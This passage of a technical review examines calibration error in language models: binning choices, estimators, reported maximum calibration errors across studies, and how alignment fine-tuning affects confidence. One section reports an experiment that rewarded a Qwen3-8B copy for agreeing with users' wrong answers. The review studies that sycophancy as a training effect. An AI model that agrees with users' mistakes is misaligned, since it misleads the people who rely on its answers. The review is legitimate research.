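| 480 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The bin that sets the MCE is one of the two whose gaps could be entirely due to chance. The best evidence of miscalibration comes from the 480 answers in the top bin, where the true gap is at least 0.08. In the bin of 20 answers, the true gap could be as large as 0.35, which would mean the model is always wrong at that confidence. Based on these data, the true MCE is between 0.08 and 0.35, and reporting this range is more useful than reporting only the estimate of 0.30.

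Equal-sized bins each hold the same number of answers, which avoids nearly empty bins, but a bin may then cover a wide range of confidence. If the researcher cuts the same 1,000 answers into 11 equal-sized bins, the 20 answers at 0.35 share the lowest bin with 71 answers at 0.55, and the gap of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.11. If the correct answers at each confidence are spread evenly across bins, the MCE is now 0.15 and comes from the top of the scale. Both results are valid, since 0.30 is the largest gap at any of the four confidences, however rare, while 0.15 is the largest gap in any bin holding an eleventh of the answers.

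Equal-sized bins also allow a firm guarantee, provided that the bins become part of the model. In histogram binning, a researcher takes a set of answers with known verdicts, cuts it into equal-sized bins, and from then on replaces any confidence that falls in a bin with the accuracy observed there. The corrected model can give only $B$ different confidences, so there is nothing left for a bin to hide. Gupta and Ramdas prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, none of these confidences is wrong by more than

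$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor N/B \rfloor - 1)}},$$

where $\lfloor N/B \rfloor$ is the number of answers per bin, rounded down. This is the Hoeffding margin from before with one answer fewer in each bin. It is a true limit on maximum error, at every confidence the corrected model can give, but it applies to the corrected confidences and says nothing about the MCE of the original model.

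The proof is difficult because the same answers determine both the bin boundaries and the accuracies. Earlier guarantees required separate data for the two steps and were much weaker. With ten bins and a 10% chance of failure, the earlier analysis required about 17,500 examples for a typical answer's confidence to be within 0.1 of the truth, while the new one requires 1,500. Requiring all ten confidences to be that accurate at once raises the new figure to 2,900.

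Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which keep the largest error below 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06 respectively, with the same 10% chance of failure. They call the choice subjective, since more bins let the model make finer distinctions but weaken the guarantee. Their numbers are still a reasonable guide for measuring MCE, and the 5 bins they suggest for 1,000 examples are well below the 10 or 15 that most papers use.

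### Rounded confidences

Stated confidences pose a different problem because they cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six assistants, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions from three test sets and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, Llama 4 Maverick 90 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values.

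Because so many answers have ratings at a few round numbers, moving a bin boundary slightly can shift a large share of them into another bin. Dai and Wang state that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU shifts by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table shows a 24% shift, from 0.082 to 0.102. Changing from ten bins of equal width to ten with equal numbers of answers lowered the same model's ECE from 0.082 to 0.051, with no change in its answers or ratings. When Dai and Wang asked for a rating from 0 to 20 instead, the two kinds of bin gave ECE values within 0.01 of each other.

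The number of bins affects both ECE and MCE, and it can affect MCE more. Suppose a model states 95% and 100% confidence equally often and is right 96% of the time in both cases. With ten bins, both values fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.975 and the gap from accuracy is 0.015. With 20 bins, they fall in separate bins, with gaps of 0.01 and 0.04. The ECE rises from 0.015 to 0.025, and the MCE from 0.015 to 0.04.

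Even the treatment of bin boundaries can change the estimate. Futami and Fujisawa's equal-width bins include their upper edge, while Gupta and colleagues' bins include their lower edge. An answer with a confidence of exactly 0.90 is therefore grouped with the 0.80s under the first definition and with the 0.90s under the second. This can matter when models state their confidence as a number, since Llama 4 Maverick gave 90 for more than a third of its answers. It hardly matters for token probabilities, which almost never equal 0.90 exactly.

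Equal-sized bins do not solve this, because they split identical confidence ratings arbitrarily. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 about 661 times and was right on 83% of those answers, a gap of 0.17 between confidence and accuracy. With ten equal-sized bins, six would contain only these answers. The gaps in those six bins would differ by chance alone, and the largest would average about 0.22.

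ECE computed from token probabilities seems less sensitive to the number of bins. Zhou and colleagues recalculated ECE from option-letter probabilities with 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, and Llama 3's average over the 14 languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. Its confidence in those languages was mostly too low, which probably explains part of this stability, since ECE hardly depends on the bins when nearly all of them are wrong in the same direction. MCE can still change with the number of bins in that case.

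Rounding does let a researcher group answers by the exact number stated, without bins, and the common values then have plenty of data. Qwen3-30B, for instance, gave 100 for about 534 of the MMLU questions and was right on 75% of them. The gap of 0.25 has a standard error of only 0.02, and averaging over different confidences cannot have hidden any of it. But Qwen3-30B used 16 different numbers on this test, and the 13 least common shared about 105 answers, or about eight each. A maximum over all 16 would depend mainly on chance in those small groups.

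### Estimators that correct for noise or avoid bins

One response to noise is to estimate its size and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* studies a method from weather forecasting that works with squared gaps. From the squared gap in each bin, it subtracts

$$\frac{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}{n-1},$$

which is roughly what noise alone would contribute. For a bin of 91 answers at 50% accuracy, the correction is 0.0028, the square of a 0.053 gap. The number of answers needed for an accurate estimate then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in direct proportion to it. The corrections work well in an average because the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, and largely cancel. A maximum allows no such cancelling, since it still selects the bin with the largest remaining error.

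Smooth ECE, a measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces bins with a sliding weighted average. It estimates accuracy at a given confidence from all the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidences. An automatic rule sets how quickly the weights fall off. According to *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the method produces a smooth reliability diagram and a single number that tracks how far the model is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. The weights change gradually with confidence, which removes the sensitivity to bin edges, but the number is still an average over answers.

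V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues propose, turns the measurement into a prediction task. It learns a correction for the confidences from four fifths of the answers and applies it to the remaining fifth, then repeats this until every answer has had a turn. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in an answer and $y_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the correction would raise the confidence and $-1$ if it would lower it. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the estimate is then

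$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(y_i - c_i).$$

In expectation, V-ECE equals the true average gap if the correction always moves confidence in the right direction, and is too low if it sometimes moves confidence the wrong way. It therefore gives a lower bound on average, whereas ordinary binning can err in either direction. Only the direction of the correction matters, so a fairly crude correction can be good enough. V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

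Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers of tabular data, using simulated outcomes drawn from known probabilities so that they knew the true errors. Most methods that learned a correction and measured the error on the same data overestimated the average calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. However, V-ECE was only as accurate as plain ECE with 15 equal-sized bins. Most of these classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the ranking might be different for badly overconfident language models.

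Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and compares each with its neighbour:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} (y_i - c_i)(y_{i+1} - c_{i+1}).$$

Two predictions with nearly equal confidence should have almost the same true gap between confidence and accuracy, while the random variation in their outcomes is independent. Multiplying their differences between confidence and outcome, then averaging over many such pairs, cancels the random variation and leaves the squared gap. The expected result is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and never exceeds the true average squared gap for any model. In tests on four classifiers of product reviews, rankECE came closer than binned estimates to a reference value calculated from 50,000 reviews. The main version assumes that no two confidences are equal, so stated percentages, which can repeat, require an extended version.

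The guarantee for rankECE is weak for small question sets. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is 0.097 on a squared scale, where a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level equals only 0.01. The paper's test for perfect calibration is more sensitive. At confidences near 0.5, it would reject perfect calibration when rankECE exceeds about 0.013, which corresponds to a uniform gap of about 0.11.

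None of these methods estimates a maximum over confidence levels. Smooth ECE and V-ECE average the size of the gap, and rankECE averages its square. V-ECE can also use other measures of distance, including some that emphasize the largest error, but it applies them to the answer options within each question and then averages over questions. The highest point of a smoothed curve would give a maximum, but the guarantees for averages do not extend to it, and where answers are scarce the curve would be as unreliable as a nearly empty bin.

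Gupta and Ramdas offer the validity plot as a compromise between the average and the maximum gap. It shows the share of answers in bins with gaps no larger than any given size. In their illustration, ten equal-sized bins have an ECE of about 0.023 and a largest gap of 0.071, and 90% of the answers are in bins with gaps below 0.04. A single bin with a large gap due to chance can set the MCE, but it changes the 90% figure much less.

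## What maximum calibration errors have been reported?

Few studies of language models report an MCE, and those few differ in almost everything that affects it. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained an open model to agree with users' mistakes and compared it with two controls. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models on forecasting real events. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) and *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) are older and cover ChatGPT and its contemporaries.

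| Study | Model | Task | Confidence | Bins | Answers | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo | Qwen3-8B, left alone | MMLU, five subjects | Letter probabilities | 11 equal-sized | 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.199 |
| Sahoo | Qwen3-8B, neutral SFT | Same | Same | Same | 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.213 |
| Sahoo | Qwen3-8B, rewarded for agreeing | Same | Same | Same | 1,000 | 0.103 | 0.223 |
| Nel | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes-or-no forecasts | Stated number | 10 equal-width | 300 | 0.120 | 0.246 |
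| Nel | Qwen3-235B | Same | Same | Same | 300 | 0.297 | 0.479 |
| Nel | Kimi-K2 | Same | Same | Same | 292 | 0.298 | 0.570 |
| Nel | GPT-5.2 | Same | Same | Same | 300 | 0.395 | 0.622 |
| Nel | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Same | Same | Same | 300 | 0.284 | 0.630 |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gaps in proofs | Rating from 1 to 5 | One per rating | 200 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | GPT-5.2 | Same | Same | Same | 200 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
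| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | Same | Same | 200 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro | ChatGPT | Sentiment, five languages | Stated percentage | 20 equal-width | 300 per language | 0.10–0.16 | 0.21–0.55 |
| Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro | ChatGPT | Common sense, five languages | Same | Same | 300 per language | 0.16–0.22 | 0.40–0.60 |
| Groot and Valdenegro-Toro | PaLM 2 | Maths word problems | Stated percentage | 10 | 100 | 0.436 | 0.866 |

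The reported maximum calibration errors range from 0.20 to 0.87. Most of the high values probably come from nearly empty bins or, in Nel's study, from a misunderstanding about what the stated number meant.

The table is not exhaustive. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), for instance, includes MCE among its four measures of calibration, and Xie and colleagues tabulate confidence and accuracy by bin for a small Qwen model after three kinds of fine-tuning. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), "MCE" stands for marginal calibration error, which averages calibration error across the answer options, so its values, such as 5.53% for Qwen3-1.7B after SFT, are not comparable with those above.

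### Rewarding a model for agreeing with mistakes

Sahoo's experiment comes closest to showing what fine-tuning does to MCE, because it measures the same model with and without the training. Sahoo started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and left one copy unchanged. He gave a second copy neutral supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with their correct answers. He trained a third copy on the same questions, but each prompt proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed.

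The third copy was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each prompt (four here) and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reply scored +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for doing neither. Words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" could raise the score by up to 0.5.

All three copies then answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions, which contained no suggested answers. Sahoo measured confidence as the normalized probability of the top option letter. This tested whether learning to agree with suggested answers on trivia would affect confidence on ordinary exam questions.

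MCE was 0.199 for the untouched copy, 0.213 after neutral fine-tuning and 0.223 after sycophantic training. ECE rose in the same order, from 0.097 to 0.099 and 0.103. Sahoo tested the sycophantic model's ECE against the other two and found p-values of 0.38 for the untouched copy and 0.41 for the neutral one. If training had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about four times in ten. Sahoo did not test the MCE differences, but each bin holds only about 91 answers, so the largest difference, 0.024, amounts to about two answers in one bin.

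Sahoo also set aside 200 of the questions to fit a correction and measured the uncorrected models again on the other 800, where the order reversed. The untouched copy had an MCE of 0.279 and the sycophantic copy 0.254. Dropping a fifth of the questions changed the untouched copy's MCE by 0.080, more than three times the largest difference between the copies on the full set. ECE hardly changed, going from 0.097 to 0.101 for the untouched copy and from 0.103 to 0.107 for the sycophantic one.

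Sahoo suggests that MCE rises across the three copies because damage builds up with successive fine-tuning. The design could not show this even without the noise, because the sycophantic copy started from the untouched weights and never went through the neutral fine-tuning.

The errors are easier to interpret than the differences between them. An MCE near 0.20 is about twice what noise alone would produce with these bins, so the miscalibration is very likely real. But a model that is overconfident by about 0.10 in every bin would have a similar MCE once noise is added, so an MCE this high doesn't mean that any one bin is much worse than the rest.

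The experiment also cannot show what alignment fine-tuning does to a base model, because all three copies were already aligned, and two were then trained further. Sahoo describes the untouched copy as raw pretrained weights, but the checkpoint is Qwen/Qwen3-8B, which has already been through post-training. Qwen releases the pretrained-only weights separately, as Qwen3-8B-Base. Elsewhere in the paper, Sahoo attributes the model's behaviour to instruction tuning and describes removing its "thinking-mode" text before scoring replies.

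That further training may have been too weak to have much effect. Before it began, Sahoo sampled three prompts and found that the model corrected the planted answer in two of them. One prompt proposed Keanu Reeves as the painter of *The Dance Class*, and the model replied that he is an actor and suggested Edgar Degas. Each planted answer was the correct answer to another question, so many were probably just as easy to reject. The training loss rose over 750 steps, which shows that the model changed, but the loss doesn't measure how often it came to agree with false statements.

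The result leaves open whether sycophancy training harms calibration. Sahoo estimates that detecting an ECE difference of 0.006 would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 questions or a stronger training signal. The significance test also pooled the two models' answers and shuffled them as if they came from unrelated questions, although both models had answered the same ones. Comparing the models question by question would have removed some of the noise and made the test more sensitive.

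### Forecasts of real events

Nel's test, KalshiBench, uses questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. Nel sampled 300 questions settled after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models, so that none could have memorized the outcomes. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and then rated its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

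The published MCEs range from 0.246 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.630 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, had an MCE of 0.622 and the highest ECE, 0.395. In its highest-confidence bin, 104 forecasts had an average confidence of 95.9% and a listed accuracy of 33.7%. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

The paper's other tables suggest a different explanation for most of this error. GPT-5.2 was right on 196 of the 300 questions, or 65.3%. But multiplying each bin's listed accuracy by its number of forecasts gives only 121 right answers, or 40%. That is exactly the number of questions whose outcome was "yes". The "accuracy" column must therefore be the share of "yes" outcomes. Comparing that share with the model's number is correct only if the number was its probability of "yes".

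GPT-5.2 very probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, not the probability of "yes". It answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. If the numbers were probabilities of "yes", it would have answered "no" at least 230 times while rating "yes" at least 50% likely. The prompt may have encouraged this, because after the request for the probability of "yes" it included the instruction that forecasts made with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time.

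This kind of mix-up can make a perfectly calibrated model appear to have a large calibration error. Suppose a model answers "no" to every question, states 95% confidence each time, and is right 95% of the time, so its true calibration error is zero. Scoring its stated confidence as the probability of "yes" compares 0.95 with a "yes" rate of 0.05 and gives an error of 0.90.

Nel also reports how often each model's answers were wrong when its confidence exceeded 90%. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of these answers. Its average confidence in the top bin was 0.959, so the gap is about 0.24, not 0.62. GPT-5.2's overall average confidence of 80.1% exceeds its accuracy by 0.148, so if it was overconfident throughout the scale, its ECE was about 0.15, not 0.395.

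The same check works for the other models:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published MCE | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.246 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.479 | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.570 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.622 | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.630 | 14.7% |

If a model reports the probability of "yes", it should give a number below 50 about as often as it answers "no". Only Claude Opus 4.5 comes close, and it also has by far the lowest published MCE. The ranking may therefore reflect which models followed the requested format more than which were calibrated. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest published MCE but the lowest error rate above 90% confidence.

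The error rates in the last column should be valid whichever way a model interpreted the number. Nel's average confidences match the bins for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 only if a low number is read as confidence in "no", so that 5 becomes 95%. A "no" forecast at 95% confidence then counts the same whether the model wrote 5 or 95. Assuming an average confidence of about 0.95 in this group, the gaps between confidence and accuracy range from roughly 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.27 for Qwen3-235B. These gaps cover only the most confident answers, and a model's MCE could occur at a different confidence level.

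Claude Opus 4.5's published MCE of 0.246 probably measures what Nel intended, but it comes from a bin of only 20 forecasts. Their average probability was 0.946, so about 19 of the events should have happened, and 14 did. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly in such a bin only about once in 2,000 tries, so the model is very likely at least somewhat overconfident there. But the standard error is about 0.10, so the true gap could easily be 0.15 or 0.35.

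All this is an inference from the published tables, and confirming it would require the models' original replies. If it is right, it also undermines Nel's finding that four of the five models do worse than a forecaster who always gives the overall rate of "yes", because that finding depends on treating the stated numbers as probabilities of "yes". It would also undermine the finding that GPT-5.2's extended reasoning damages its calibration. Nel's practical advice, to expect error rates of 20% to 30% when a model states more than 90% confidence, fits the corrected reading much better than it fits the published MCEs.

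### Confidence in completed proofs

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, tests logical reasoning with proofs that a program can check. One task uses 200 proofs about equations, each missing a run of steps. The average proof has about 19 steps and the average gap about 12. A model must supply steps that fill the gap, or return an empty list to indicate that the gap can't be filled, and rate its confidence in the result from 1 to 5.

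Arkoudas and Batzoglou first asked the models to give their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, but the models used only a few values. The researchers then switched to five confidence levels and assigned them the probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95. Each level is its own bin, and the size of its calibration gap depends on the probability assigned to it.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had much lower ECEs than the other models, at 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13. Their MCEs were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.22, respectively. Because Gemini's ECE was so low, its worst level can have held at most about 16% of its answers, or 33 of the 200. For GPT-5.2, the limit is about 25%, or 50 answers.

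The true MCEs are probably much smaller. Gemini's gap at the highest level was 0.12, the same as its ECE, as expected if it gave almost every answer at that level. Its MCE would then come from a handful of answers. The size of the MCE also fits this, because a gap of 0.75 results when a model's only answer at level 4 is wrong or its only answer at level 2 is right. A single answer at level 3 produces a gap of 0.5, which is GPT-5.2's MCE, whether the answer is right or wrong.

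The calibration error at the highest confidence level, level 5, matters more to anyone deciding which proofs to accept. It was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2's low error depends partly on counting level 5 as a probability of 0.95. The instructions described level 5 as perfect confidence, and counting it as 1.0 would raise the error to about 0.05. GPT-5.2's level 5 ratings were still informative, since the model was right about 95% of the time at that level but filled only 61% of the gaps correctly overall.

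Large errors also appeared where there was plenty of data. Mistral's Magistral, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 solved between 1% and 4% of the problems and had gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.7 to 0.9. When a model is almost always wrong, this gap is close to its stated confidence at any level. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed differently, each returning an empty list for more than 150 of the 200 proofs, although only seven proof gaps were impossible to fill. Their median confidence in these wrong verdicts was 4. Their explanations often cited the problem's complexity, which is a reason for doubt but not evidence that no solution exists.

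### Newer tests without a published MCE

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The paper reports ECE with ten equal-width bins but no MCE.

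MCE is at least as large as ECE when both use the same bins. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an average ECE of 0.344 over the three runs, so its average MCE was at least that large. For the other 14 models, the minimum ranges from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting to 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an ECE of 0.053. Each of these values is partly noise because the 200 answers were spread over ten bins.

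The scoring may also make models that refuse to answer look better calibrated than they are. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by design because each question has four options. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Across the models, most refusals came on questions about the exact words of books, where many models cited copyright.

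The results do not support the idea that more reasoning harms calibration. GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The low setting did worst, although the differences are not large compared with the variation between runs. This comparison uses one underlying model at different settings, whereas Nel compared GPT-5.2 with models from other companies.

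Aligned models can also be underconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in this test. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found underconfidence on LifeEval, which has four levels of difficulty. On questions with a 20-year margin for error, models stated 80.5% confidence on average and were right 92.0% of the time. That gap of 0.115 is for a level of difficulty rather than a band of confidence, so it is not an MCE. It does show that a model can be underconfident on easy questions, even if it is overconfident on hard ones, when its stated confidence changes too little with difficulty.

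### ChatGPT and its contemporaries

Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro tested the May 2023 version of ChatGPT by pasting questions into its website in batches of 15. It classified the sentiment of tweets and answered common-sense questions in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, and stated its confidence in each answer, which was never below 50%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.22, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) was between 0.21 and 0.60.

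Eight of the ten MCEs are exact multiples of 5%: three of 60%, two of 40%, and one each of 45%, 50% and 55%. ChatGPT rarely gave its lowest confidence ratings, which were around 50% to 60%. A bin holding a single answer at 60% confidence has a gap of 60% if the answer is wrong or 40% if it is right. Other combinations could produce the same MCEs, but bins with only one or two answers are the simplest explanation for most of them. Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro warn that bins with few answers may have distorted the MCE.

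Groot and Valdenegro-Toro repeated the approach in December 2023 with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, using 100 examples per task. The only MCE they report is the 0.866 for PaLM 2 on maths word problems. PaLM 2 solved 56% of the problems, so this figure cannot come from the top bin, which held almost all the answers. It probably comes from the bin below, with an average confidence of 86.6% and every answer wrong. That bin could have held at most three answers, because PaLM 2's average confidence over all 100 problems was 99.6%.

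GPT-3.5's error on the same problems is more believable, though the paper gives no MCE for it. GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, but it solved 25% of the problems, for an ECE of 0.748. Its MCE was therefore at least that high. Nearly all 100 answers were in one bin, so chance can explain very little of the gap. The prompt told the models not to write out intermediate steps, which probably lowered their accuracy a good deal.

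GPT-3.5's calibration also varied widely by task. Its ECE was 0.036 on sentiment, 0.127 on identifying names in text, and 0.748 on mathematics. Its average confidence was similarly high on names (95.5%) and mathematics (99.8%), but its accuracy was 82.7% on names and 25% on mathematics. GPT-4 was well calibrated on mathematics mainly because it solved 93% of the problems. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ask whether GPT-4 was better at estimating its own uncertainty or just right more often.

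### The range that survives

For capable models from 2025 and 2026, the best-supported large gaps are between about 0.15 and 0.30. GPT-5.2's gap of roughly 0.24 on its most confident forecasts comes from about 100 answers. Dai and Wang's ratings on MMLU are firmer evidence, with gaps of 0.17 and 0.25 for two models on more than 500 answers each. Sahoo's values for a small open model are similar, at 0.20 to 0.28, though noise probably inflates them.

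Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with a usable MCE from two different tests, and the two values are close, at 0.246 on forecasts and 0.22 on proofs. Its ECE was 0.120 on the forecasts, 0.13 on the proofs, and 0.141 on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' questions. The agreement between the MCEs may be partly luck, since the tests use different scales and the forecast MCE depends on 20 forecasts.

MCE can exceed this range. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's MCE must be at least 0.34 on one recent test, and weak models have well-supported gaps of 0.7 or more between confidence and accuracy on problems they nearly always get wrong. If a model states at least 90% confidence in every answer, its MCE is at least 0.90 minus its accuracy, so a hard enough task can push its MCE to about 0.90 or higher. The published values of 0.5 to 0.87 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and PaLM 2 are much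 weaker evidence, because they probably reflect a few answers or a misread number.

All the MCEs in the table come from models that had already had alignment fine-tuning. They show how large the error can be in aligned models, but not how much of it the alignment caused.

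## Does alignment fine-tuning raise calibration error, and at which stage?

Nearly all studies that measure the same model before and after alignment fine-tuning report ECE, not MCE. Most find that fine-tuning raises ECE, often to several times its earlier value. The increase is clearest on exam and trivia questions when confidence comes from token probabilities. One study of a different task found no consistent effect. The evidence is mixed on how much of the increase comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and how much from preference training.

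A rise in ECE does not prove that MCE rose too, because the base model's MCE may also have been far above its ECE. But MCE cannot be lower than ECE, and a low ECE means that few answers fall in bins with large gaps. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.018 as a base model and 0.262 as an assistant. The assistant's MCE was therefore at least 0.262, while the base model could have a gap that large only in a bin with less than 7% of its answers.

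### Multiple-choice questions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early result. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI scored the probabilities of all four option letters. When the top letter's probability is too high, the other three are too low by the same total, so the average gap across the four letters is about half the top letter's gap, unless gaps cancel within bins. An ECE of 0.074 therefore suggests that GPT-4 was overconfident by about 0.15 in its top answers. OpenAI compared only the start and end of post-training, so the result does not show which stage raised the error.

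Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured top-answer ECE for four aligned open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two similar tests. ECE was 0.142 for Vicuna 7B, 0.156 for OLMo 2 7B, 0.195 for the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.201 for a version of Mistral 7B. On a separate set of school science questions, it ranged from 0.085 to 0.133.

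These values are close to the estimate for GPT-4, but they are probably worse than typical because Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly for their poor calibration. They call poor calibration after preference training universal, yet they left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which showed "decent" calibration in their tests. Their table also has no values from before alignment, so it shows the size of the error but not how much training raised it. The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers describe only SFT on conversations that users had shared, so its 0.142 probably doesn't reflect any preference training.

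Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They tested their six assistants on MMLU in the chat format, and also gave the assistants and their base models the same plain prompt. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigns to the option letters.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, aligned, plain prompt | ECE, aligned, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned, chat format |
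|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

ECE rose for all six models even with the plain prompt, from an average of 0.062 to 0.193. The chat format raised the average further, to 0.220, so the training itself accounts for more than 80% of the total increase.

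The paper describes these ECEs as covering all four options, but some are too large for that. Gemma 3 4B answered 58.1% of questions correctly in the chat format, so its top answers can be overconfident by at most 0.419 on average, and its all-option ECE should be no more than about 0.21. The reported ECE is 0.421 and the Brier score is 0.416. Both are close to 0.419, the score on each measure for a model with the same accuracy that gave every chosen letter a probability of 100%, if only top answers were scored. The table's figures therefore very probably cover only top answers. If so, the paper's comparison of letter probabilities with stated percentages mixes two kinds of scoring.

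Top-answer scoring would also make the increase in calibration error harder to dismiss. Accuracy rose for every model, which on its own would have lowered an overconfident model's error, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy.

In each family, ECE rose less for the larger model, but this doesn't necessarily mean that alignment affected it less. Gemma 3 27B has 74.5% accuracy, so it can't be overconfident by more than 0.255 on average, and its ECE is already 0.245. Both Gemma assistants are close to certain about almost every answer, and the larger one has the lower ECE because it is right more often.

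ECE was also higher after alignment for all six models when they were asked about their confidence, whether through P(True), stated percentages or the verbal scale, and with or without the chat format. In the chat format, average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True), from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages and from 0.34 to 0.50 for the verbal scale. The base models' stated percentages were poorly calibrated even before alignment, so base models are not well calibrated by every method.

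### Factual questions without options

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Each model wrote a short answer, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as the confidence. They marked an answer right if it contained any accepted name for the correct person, place or thing, and calculated ECE with ten bins.

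| Model | ECE, base | ECE, aligned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 51.0% | 43.4% |

These are the largest increases in any comparison on factual or exam questions, apart from Gemma 3 4B's. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, which would have raised ECE by roughly 0.08 to 0.11 if confidence had stayed the same. ECE actually rose by 0.24 to 0.36, so lower accuracy explains between a fifth and two fifths of the increases.

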